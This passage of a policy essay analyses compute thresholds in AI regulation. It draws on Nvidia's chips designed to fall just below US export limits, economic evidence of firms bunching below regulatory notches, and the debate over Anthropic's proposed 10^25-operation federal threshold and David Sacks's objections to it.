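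Research on biological models already has this difficulty. Dividing 57 tools among eight categories leaves about seven in each. If the 57 were a random sample, 13 Red ratings would put the true share of Red-rated tools between about 14% and 35%, while two Red ratings among seven would put it between 8% and 64%. When Epoch AI separated specialised tools from protein language models, it had 17 of the former and 18 of the latter. With a wider selection of specialised tools, its estimate of their yearly growth in compute ranged from 0.3-fold to 22-fold, so Epoch AI could not rule out that compute was shrinking.

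Finer sorting also takes more work. If an expert needed two weeks to rate a tool, the 57 on the shortlist would take one person about two years, and all 1,131 would take 43. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a plan to reduce this work by having a language model screen the tools first and experts review the ones it selects. Developers would also get a calculator for rating their own tools, though RAND does not intend it as a safety certificate.

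Each new class also adds a boundary that developers and officials can argue over, as with the word "primarily", and that developers can design around. Zakaria warns that fixed categories miss risks at their edges, and that the boundaries between biological tools and general-purpose AI are blurring. A general-purpose model can plan an experiment and run a small biological tool to carry out part of it. A regulator who rates the two separately may find each acceptable and miss the risk of using them together, just as an insurer could miss the danger of a fireworks shop next to a welding workshop by rating each alone.

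## Chip export limits: products designed to fall below a threshold

Between 2022 and 2025, Nvidia designed three rounds of AI chips to fall just below US export limits. Chipmakers usually publish their products' specifications, so outsiders can see how close most of these chips came to a limit. Outsiders can seldom do this for AI models, because developers keep their compute totals private.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, sets the limits to keep China from training advanced AI for military use. It can't observe what a buyer will do with a chip, so it uses the chip's technical performance as a proxy.

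### The 2022 limits and the chips with slower connections

In October 2022 BIS began to require a license to export to China any chip that reached two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The second was a speed limit for the *interconnect*, the link through which a chip exchanges data with other chips. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives that limit as 600 gigabytes per second and notes that BIS would presume against granting most licenses.

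Measuring the interconnect made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to share their results constantly. But a chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could choose which one to stay under. Its A100 scored 4,992 for processing and had an interconnect of exactly 600. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same processing score and an interconnect of 400. It later also slowed the interconnect of its much faster H100 and sold that version as the H800.

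The Chinese company DeepSeek showed what the H800 could do. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model V3 on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

In DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed close to the best American models of the time. DeepSeek's engineers got around the H800's slow interconnect partly by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, for moving data. The limit therefore made DeepSeek do a lot of extra engineering, but it did not prevent the training run. The H800 was a false negative because the rule allowed it even though it could be used for the kind of training BIS was trying to stop.

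V3 is weaker evidence against chip limits in general. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until late 2023, so V3 shows that the 2022 threshold measured the wrong thing but doesn't show that later thresholds failed. DeepSeek might also have trained V3 sooner or more cheaply with unrestricted chips. V3 needed only a third of the compute that would bring a model under the European presumption, but nothing suggests that DeepSeek was trying to stay below that threshold.

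### Total performance and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect limit. Under the rules it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a chip would need a license if it exceeded either a limit on processing performance or a new limit on *performance density*, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

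The density limit addressed an obvious way around the first limit, which was to replace each restricted chip with several smaller ones. Three chips that score 1,600 each can together do the work of one that scores 4,800. If the small chips use equally advanced technology, their performance per square millimeter is just as high, so the density limit covers them. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* gives the thresholds, which also define an intermediate class of chips.

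| Treatment of data-center chips for China | Processing score | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| License required | 4,800 or more | Any |
| License required | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Both the A800 and the H800 now needed a license, though the A800 only just exceeded the limits. Within a month, there were reports of three replacements, the H20, L20 and L2. The research firm SemiAnalysis had thought the government had closed every loophole, but it now said Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line", according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules with new GPUs*.

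The H20 shows how precisely a chip can be designed to fall below a threshold. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, it performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is 148 × 16, or 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which Nvidia would have had to notify BIS. Wccftech also reported a density of 2.9, against a limit of 3.2 for a chip with that score. Nvidia kept the density low by using the full-sized H100 chip with much of it switched off, since the unused area still counts in the density calculation.

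| Chip | Processing score | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

Judged by how much capability Nvidia had to remove from its chips, the 2023 rule worked far better than the 2022 rule. Nvidia got below the 2022 threshold by cutting interconnect speed by a third or more, with no loss of processing performance. It got below the 2023 threshold by cutting the H100's processing performance by 85%, which matters a great deal for training. A threshold can still reduce risk when a company designs a product to fall below it, because the redesign may remove most of what made the product dangerous.

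But Nvidia also restored the H20's interconnect speed, which the rule no longer measured, to 900 gigabytes per second, and gave the chip faster memory than the H100 has. Memory speed matters most when people use a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as the model generates text. The H20 was therefore good for running models, though poor for training them. Its speed at running models became more important from late 2024, when developers began to release models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

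### The rules from 2025 to late 2026

The H20 reached Chinese customers in early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. The US government restricted it in April 2025. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025) describes a new license requirement for the H20 and any chip with equivalent memory speed or interconnect. Notebookcheck reported that Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory because of the restrictions.

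Nvidia later made the RTX 6000D. Tom's Hardware put its memory bandwidth at about 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the export limit of 1,400, although Nvidia had not published formal specifications. This chip sold badly. A consumer card that cost half as much on the grey market did better at some of the same work, and China then reportedly barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

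In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened these limits. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption against licenses for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and BIS now decides these applications case by case. The rule names AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200, which has almost seven times the processing score of the H20. Sales to China and Macau can't exceed half the number of chips sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to check samples from each shipment.

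The MI325X scores about 20,900, only 0.4% below the new threshold. AMD had already launched the chip in 2024, so officials set the threshold to fit the chip, the reverse of what happened with the H20. BIS also limited the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which stops a company from designing a new chip to qualify.

These rules applied to shipments of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data center in another country. BIS asked for advice about this in October 2023 and acted in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies based in China or in other places under a US arms embargo.

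The 12-million-point limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s add up to about 32 million points, well over the limit. But the threshold restricts how fast a customer can compute, not how much it computes in total, so a company that rented just under 12 million points could still repeat the V3 training run in about five months instead of eight weeks. BIS anticipated that operators might divide a customer's work among several sites, so it counts linked data centers as one.

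### The economics of a notch

A simple model shows why a threshold attracts products just below it, and how far the attraction reaches. Suppose that a developer gains v·ln(C) from training a model with compute C, so that each doubling of compute is worth the same amount, and that each unit of compute costs p. Its profit is:

v·ln(C) − p·C

The developer adds compute until another unit earns no more than it costs. This happens when v/C = p, so it chooses C* = v/p. Its compute bill is then p·C* = v, so v is also what it would spend on compute without a rule.

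Now suppose a law imposes duties on models above a threshold T, and C* is higher than T. If the developer stops at T instead, it gives up some value but saves on compute. The net loss is:

v × [ln(C*/T) − 1 + T/C*]

A developer that wants 1.4 times T loses v × (0.336 − 1 + 0.714), or about 5% of v, by stopping at T. If the duties cost 5% of v, every developer that wants between T and about 1.4T will stop at T. The table gives other cases, and its last column uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year.

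| Cost of the duties, as a share of v | Developers stop at T if they want up to | Largest cut in compute | Progress in methods that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.16T | 13% | 1 month |
| 5% | 1.40T | 28% | 2 months |
| 20% | 2.03T | 51% | 5 months |

Small duties deter a surprisingly wide range of developers because a developer loses very little by training a model slightly smaller than it would prefer. A developer that wants 50 times T would lose almost three times its whole compute budget by stopping at T, so no plausible duty would keep it below the threshold. In this model, the leading developers cross the threshold, and the duty holds back only those that would have been just above it.

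The same duties cause more avoidance at a low threshold than at a high one. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^25 operations cost $7 million and 10^26 cost $70 million. Duties that cost $3 million would keep developers that want up to 2.1 × 10^25 operations below the European threshold, but would keep only those that want up to 1.3 × 10^26 below the Californian one. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. After one doubling, 10^25 operations would cost $3.5 million, and the same duties would keep developers that want up to 2.6 × 10^25 below the European threshold. Avoidance therefore increases as computation gets cheaper, even if the law doesn't change.

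### Bunching by carmakers and employers

Economists have found this behavior wherever a notch is large and the data are good. In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod studied American fuel economy rules. The official label on a new car rounds its mileage to a whole number, so 22.4 miles per gallon appears as 22 and 22.5 appears as 23. A federal tax on inefficient cars also changes in steps. Sallee and Slemrod found more cars than expected just above these cutoffs and fewer just below. Carmakers were making small design changes to gain the last tenth of a mile per gallon.

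Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found a more harmful response in Japan, in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018). Japan set fuel-economy targets by weight class, with easier targets for heavier cars. A carmaker could meet its target by improving the engine or by making the car heavy enough for the next class. Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers added an average of about 110 kilograms to about 10% of vehicles. The rule was meant to reduce fuel use, but it encouraged heavier cars, which burn more fuel and do more damage in crashes.

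President Biden's rule for biological models could have had a similar effect. Its lower threshold applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could in principle have escaped it by adding ordinary text to the training data, producing a model with the same biological knowledge and more general ability.

In France, many labor laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that many more French firms have 49 employees than 50. They estimate that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor, and that the total loss was 3.4% of national income, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. Most of the loss in their main estimate therefore comes from France's rigid wages,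 which have no close equivalent in AI.

The shortage of firms with 50 employees is larger in tax declarations than in payroll records, so some employers probably had 50 workers and reported 49. Bunching in reported figures can therefore mean that firms have changed what they do, how they count, or both.

### How a model can end up below a threshold

A developer near a threshold also has some choice about what to count as training compute. Heim and Koessler pointed out in 2024 that there was no standard way to measure it. They thought the details hardly mattered, because the largest training runs were growing fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a developer far above a threshold, but for one close to it, a 20% difference decides whether it is over.

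The biggest question in measuring training compute is whether to include compute used after pretraining. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and because outside companies often fine-tune the same model many times. But they also cited estimates that work after pretraining can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. A model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pretraining and 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would be below the European threshold under their method but above it under the European Commission's, which counts both.

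Training in stages raises a related problem when different companies carry out the stages, a case the European rules do not fully cover. A developer might also release several related models and treat each as a separate product, even though they shared most of their training.

Technique matters more than either, at least in the long run, because distillation, better data and more computation per question all reduce the training compute needed for a given ability. In their comments on the draft of California's report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call distilled and derivative models a meaningful obstacle for compute thresholds. They suggest that a developer with several similar models should have to do the paperwork only once, but that rules against particular dangers may need to cover every version.

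Distilling models and improving methods are legitimate in themselves. Developers have good commercial reasons to do both, and most would do so even if no threshold existed, so it is hard for outsiders to identify deliberate avoidance.

### Looking for bunching at 10^25 and 10^26

No study seems to have tested for bunching at the European or Californian threshold, and undisclosed compute makes such a test almost impossible for outsiders. If 30 models would be spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^25 and 10^26 operations without a notch, about four would fall between 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, and the chance of finding none there by luck would be about 1%. If the duties cost 5% of v, the notch model predicts none in that range. Exact totals for 30 models would therefore be enough for a fairly good test. But outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would make some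 models at the threshold appear to be inside the gap and so hide it.

Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26, which efficient methods explain better than bunching does. He described many of the models as using considerably less than 10^26, whereas bunching would put them just below it. Anthropic also had little to gain from keeping one more model under the threshold, because California's main duties apply to the developer once it has trained a single frontier model, and a second one adds only a few. The incentive to stop at 10^26 is strongest for a company that has never crossed it.

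The European Union attaches duties to each model, but a company that already evaluates one large model can reuse much of that work for the next. So there too, companies about to cross the threshold for the first time have the strongest reason to stay below it, and these are often the companies outsiders know least about.

The Commission's AI Office is better placed to run the test. It receives notifications for models above 10^25, and it can ask providers of most general-purpose models below that level for documents stating how much compute was used. It would need both, because notifications could show a gap above the threshold but not a cluster below it. As the MI325X shows, a cluster alone would not prove avoidance, because companies also choose round numbers and lawmakers sometimes set a threshold to suit an existing product.

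### When less compute still means less risk

In response to worries about avoidance, Heim and Koessler argue that cutting compute also makes a model less capable, as long as methods stay the same. They say a developer could more easily adjust a model's score on a single benchmark without affecting much else. They regard better methods as natural progress, not active circumvention.

This argument is strong for a developer far above a threshold. If a company that wanted to use 10^26 operations stopped at 10^25 to avoid the European duties, its model would be much weaker, and society would get a less dangerous model instead of a regulated one. The H20 is the closest parallel, since Nvidia had to give up most of the H100's processing performance to sell it.

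The argument is weaker close to the threshold. At the rate that Ho and colleagues found in Meta's Llama models, cutting compute from 1.4 × 10^25 to 10^25 lowers ability by about 0.06 points, compared with a gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A developer that makes this cut avoids all of the duties with almost no loss of ability, so for these developers the threshold removes safeguards but reduces risk very little.

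The argument fails once improvements in methods exceed the cut in compute. If efficiency has risen by a factor e since lawmakers chose the threshold, a developer can reduce its compute by a factor of up to e and still match the model it could have trained at the start. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer that needed 5 × 10^25 operations could do the same work with just under 10^25 about 11 months later, whether or not it wanted to avoid the law. A notch also makes such improvements worth more to developers just above the threshold, who save the cost of the duties as well as the computation.

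### Comparing the remedies

Graduated duties reduce what a developer gains by stopping below a threshold. Suppose a regulator replaces one set of duties costing 5% of v with five sets costing 1% each, at widely spaced thresholds. Each step holds back developers that want up to 1.16 times its threshold. If developers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, slightly more than twice as many hold back as under the single threshold. But the largest cut falls from 28% to 13%, and, most valuably for safety, a developer that stops below one step escapes only a fifth of the duties.

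If a duty's burden rose smoothly with compute, developers would have no reason to stop at a particular amount. Testing requirements can work this way, by requiring more hours for larger models, but incident reporting can't, because a developer either reports or doesn't. Graduated rules also fail if the lowest class is attractive enough. The 2023 chip rules had an intermediate class that required only a notice, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below that as well.

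Anti-avoidance rules work best when they don't depend on anyone's motives. BIS counts linked data centers together and treats a foreign subsidiary like its Chinese parent, so officials don't have to prove intent. Rules for AI models could similarly add up the compute used in every stage of a model's training, whichever company carried it out. Tax authorities often go further and disregard arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. A similar rule for compute would be hard to apply, because a developer that stops at 9.5 × 10^24 operations can say, perhaps truthfully, that it ran out of money. No anti-avoidance rule can deal with better methods, since developing them is not avoidance.

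Adding measures to a rule makes it harder to avoid if meeting any one of them is enough, but easier to avoid if a product has to meet them all. Under the 2022 chip rules, a chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia reduced the one that was cheaper to reduce. In 2023 reaching either limit was enough, so Nvidia had to reduce both processing performance and density, at a much higher cost. California's main duties apply only when compute and revenue are both high. In the European Union, a model can also enter the regulated class by designation.

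Adding alternative criteria produces more false positives and makes the rule more complicated. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), one commenter complained that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rule, and that smaller companies would restrict legitimate trade to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified its calculations. Arnold and Bernardo recommend pairing compute with tests of what a model can do. These tests follow risk more closely, though developers can also game the scores.

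*Frequent revision* is the only one of these remedies that addresses better methods, but companies can move faster than officials. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised in 2023 to update the chip rules at least once a year. Nvidia's new designs appeared about a month after each of the first two rules, while the government took about a year to restrict the A800 and about a year and a half to restrict the H20. Advance notice makes this lag worse. When companies asked for more time to prepare, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

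Sudden changes are also expensive, as Nvidia's $4.5 billion write-off shows. Arnold and Bernardo suggest reviews at regular intervals and a clause in the statute limiting what officials may change. The clause could, for example, confine the law to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk. In April 2025 they warned that California would probably leave updating out of its AI laws unless someone championed it. That September, the state passed SB 53 without giving any official the power to change its threshold.

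Model thresholds would probably work best with a simple rule that counts all of a model's training compute, a second criterion for including models that the compute rule misses, and a scheduled review. Graduated duties would help most at 10^25, where compliance costs are large relative to training costs. They matter less at 10^26, because a company that can afford such a training run has little reason to shrink it.

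### Country tiers, which no company could change

Regulators can also prevent redesign by classifying people or companies by a trait they can't change. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted buyers of advanced chips by country. JD Supra lists 18 destinations in the favored tier, including the United States, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier. Most of the world, including some European Union members such as Poland and Portugal, was in the middle tier.

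A data-center company in Warsaw could not change Poland's tier, however good its security was. Stone and Kokott raised the same objection to pricing insurance by sex, although a company has a weaker claim to individual treatment than a person does. The rule offered two partial exceptions, described in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Each buyer had an annual allowance of 26.9 million points of processing performance, equal to about 1,700 H100s. Data-center operators could also apply for their own approval, a form of individual underwriting.

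The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. But the document rescinding it also added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are outside the embargoed group. According to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the Commerce Secretary judged the risk of diversion in these countries to be higher than normal. Buyers with American parent companies can qualify for an exemption.

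Export rules that use the place of delivery as a proxy for risk can't be avoided by redesigning the product, as Nvidia did with the H100. But the danger depends on where the chips or their computing power end up. A smuggler can send the next shipment through a country that is not on the list, while an honest company in Malaysia has to apply for a license.

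## The proposed US federal threshold of 10^25 and the objection from smaller developers

Anthropic wants Congress to adopt a federal threshold of 10^25 operations, the same as Europe's and a tenth of California's. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a rule aimed at others would burden American start-ups. He argues that the threshold will in time cover ordinary start-ups and protect the companies already in the lead.

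### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would impose duties only on large developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train. A developer counts as large if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups with no sales yet, which California's revenue test misses.

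Covered developers would have to test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also have to:

- publish and follow a safety framework, and certify each year that they had done so
- publish a report on their overall risks at least every six months
- publish test results when they release a model that is materially more capable, or has materially weaker safeguards, than their earlier ones
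- report critical safety incidents within 15 days
- give an independent evaluator access to their best models and unredacted reports, and let the evaluator publish a review
- protect their models against theft by outsiders and staff, and test those defences

Fines would rise with repeated violations and a company's worldwide revenue. At least once a year, an agency would review which developers the law should cover. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and suggests that a threshold based on models' abilities might then make sense. It lists several ways a government could block a dangerous model but doesn't choose among them.

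### The leaked draft and its rivals

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft translated the June ideas into legislative language.

The draft left out some of Anthropic's stronger ideas. In June the company had suggested standards for evaluators, possibly a licence, and random assignment in high-stakes cases so that developers couldn't choose a lenient evaluator. Under the draft, evaluators certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The developer could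 pay the evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) had reported Anthropic's position that Congress should override state laws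 only as part of a "rigorous" federal law.

Cimino replied that Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws. He defended the courts' role in guarding against abuse, and accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds, which came from California law. By early December 2026, it appeared that no revised text was public and no member of Congress had introduced the draft.

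Other proposals in Congress include the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that dates from July. It grew out of a June discussion draft whose main duties, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, also fell on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. In September, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a bill, which it described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed when a new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

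Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for more than the draft contains. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes evaluators working inside the companies, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Cimino said in October that Amodei's earlier ideas about pacing were too new for Anthropic to have included in the draft.

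### The case against the threshold

By September 2026, Sacks no longer held the post known as "AI czar", but in July ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) had identified him as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Two September reports that describe his job differently can therefore both be right. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, treated his White House role as over, while CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him a top Trump adviser on AI.

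Sacks accepted in an October post that some of the draft bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which reproduces the start of the post. He objected that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30 he added that leading models take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich companies can absorb the bill's costs more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

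He is right that many of the costs would be largely fixed. An evaluator needs about as long to test a model for knowledge of pathogens whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million, and someone has to write the risk report either way. Suppose the duties cost every developer $5 million a year.

| Developer | Yearly AI revenue | Cost of the duties, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $25 million | 20% |
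| Mid-sized developer | $500 million | 1% |
| Leading developer | $40 billion | 0.0125% |

To recover the cost from the same customers, the start-up would have to raise its prices by a fifth, while the leading developer would hardly need to raise its own. Start-ups often compete on price, so this could put some of them out of business without making the leaders any safer.

The problem would grow as computation became cheaper. If the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, a training run of 10^25 operations, which cost about $7 million in 2024, will cost about $900,000 in 2030. Many start-ups could then afford one, and the yearly duties would cost more than five times as much as the training.

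Delay could also hurt smaller developers, because a start-up with only one product can't wait for approval as easily as a company with a dozen. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Sacks warning of "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and arguing that China would not accept the same constraints.

### How the objection fares against the text

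Under the June framework, the start-up in the table would have no duties unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. The heaviest burden in the example would be 1% of revenue, for a developer that had just reached $500 million in revenue. A developer that qualified through its research spending would pay at most 0.5% of that spending. Sacks's argument about fixed costs is therefore a strong objection to a compute threshold alone, but a weak one to the combination Anthropic published.

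Anthropic has supported such exemptions for some time. The Decoder reports that its co-founder Jack Clark answered an earlier accusation from Sacks by arguing that simple rules, with thresholds protecting start-ups, could help the whole industry. Anthropic also praised the exemptions for smaller companies when it endorsed California's SB 53.

The size test also creates a notch, but probably not a harmful one. A developer that keeps 20% of each extra dollar of revenue as profit would need another $25 million to pay for duties that cost $5 million, so it might prefer $499 million in sales to $510 million. But a company whose revenue doubles every year has little reason to hold back, because it grows from $500 million to $525 million in under a month.

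Exempting small rivals would also give them a slight cost advantage over the leaders, the opposite of what Sacks fears. The accusation that Anthropic is protecting itself is more convincing when applied to other parts of the draft. Companies of Anthropic's size would save money if one federal law replaced several state laws and lenient evaluators replaced strict ones.

Under the June framework, developers would publish test results when they released a model, without waiting for approval, so it would not create Sacks's queue either. The agency would act if it found a violation. Amodei's November proposals would make some companies wait, mainly those that use one very strong model to build the next.

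Fortune defends regulation differently, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they face many rules. The comparison is weak because restaurants compete mostly with their neighbours, who face the same rules and have similar costs. The count also leaves out any restaurants that the rules kept from opening.

Part of Sacks's objection still stands, because the $500 million threshold would rise only with inflation, and AI revenue is growing much faster than prices. A company with $50 million in AI revenue that grows by 60% a year would reach the threshold in about five years. It would no longer be an ordinary start-up by then, but "AI-derived revenue" could come to cover a large share of all software sales as AI becomes part of most products.

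The framework leaves open whether a company that adapts a freely downloadable model must count the operations used to train the original. Sacks has pointed out that two American companies, Cursor and Thinking Machines, built on one such model, the Chinese Kimi K2.5. If those operations count, a software company with large AI sales could enter the class after spending a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning. Congress could avoid this by copying Europe's one-third rule for adapted models.

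Sacks's figure of 10^27 operations is doubtful, at least as a description of all leading models. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a threshold close to 10^27 would exempt most or all of them. Better training methods also weaken the argument that models at 10^25 are far behind. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer using 10^25 operations can match a model trained with 10^27 about 31 months earlier. Start-ups that cross the 10^25 threshold in 2029 could therefore have models as capable as the ones Sacks is willing to regulate now. Whether they should have the same duties depends on how well society can defend itself against those abilities by then.

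Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, has replied differently, saying that the lower threshold would burden Anthropic more than most. Kaplan's disclosure supports this if the burden is measured by the number of additional models covered. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would newly cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but it would make less difference to a competitor whose main models take 10^27.

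The extra cost to Anthropic would probably be small, though. Most of the duties in the framework apply to the developer as a whole, so a single model above 10^26 would trigger them under either threshold. The lower threshold would then mainly add test reports for individual models, which Anthropic already publishes. McCandlish's claim would matter much more if none of the company's models exceeded 10^26, because the higher threshold would then exempt Anthropic entirely. In either case, the size test, rather than the cost to Anthropic, addresses a start-up's worry about its own costs.

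McCandlish's reply is at least consistent with what Anthropic wrote when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. The company called 10^26 an "acceptable starting point" but warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models.

### Liability as a substitute

Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, rather than on a system of approvals. Liability has an advantage over any threshold, because a developer that reduces the harm it can expect to cause also reduces what it expects to pay, without an official having to decide which class it belongs to.

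Liability gives small developers the least reason to prevent catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. Its expected harm to others is $1 million a year, but its own expected loss is only $20,000. A safeguard that cost $100,000 a year and halved the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected harm but save the company only $10,000, so the company would have no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive if insurers could price the risk.

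The two approaches can work together. According to Constantin, strict European rules on product liability start on December 9, 2026. They will apply alongside the AI Act's duties.

### Classifying developers instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would give model thresholds a smaller role. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, they argue that frontier AI rules should apply to developers based on what kind of organisation they are. A law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or compute. Many of the law's duties would then concern how the company works, and fewer would concern the properties of a particular model.

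Total spending is a suitable measure for companies whose risk doesn't come from one training run. A developer may run thousands of experiments, use unreleased models inside the company, and distil a large model into several small ones, and its total spending reflects all of this work. Spending is also hard to manipulate. A company can make one model slightly smaller without losing much, but cutting its whole research budget would put it behind its competitors.

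Arnold and Bernardo, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI writing in their own names, had taken the other side two months earlier. They argue that advanced general-purpose models pose distinctive problems because of the models' own characteristics, and that the companies behind them vary widely. Compute is closer to the source of those problems than a company's budget is. For now, they prefer compute thresholds to developer thresholds, provided lawmakers combine compute thresholds with other measures.

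Anthropic's proposal uses both. Four invented developers show where the methods differ.

| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered by compute test | Covered by size test | Covered by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with efficient methods | 2 × 10^25 | $30 million | $60 million | Yes | No | No |
| New lab with no product yet | 3 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
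| Maker of driverless cars | 5 × 10^24 | $100 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes | No |
| Large lab with efficient methods | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

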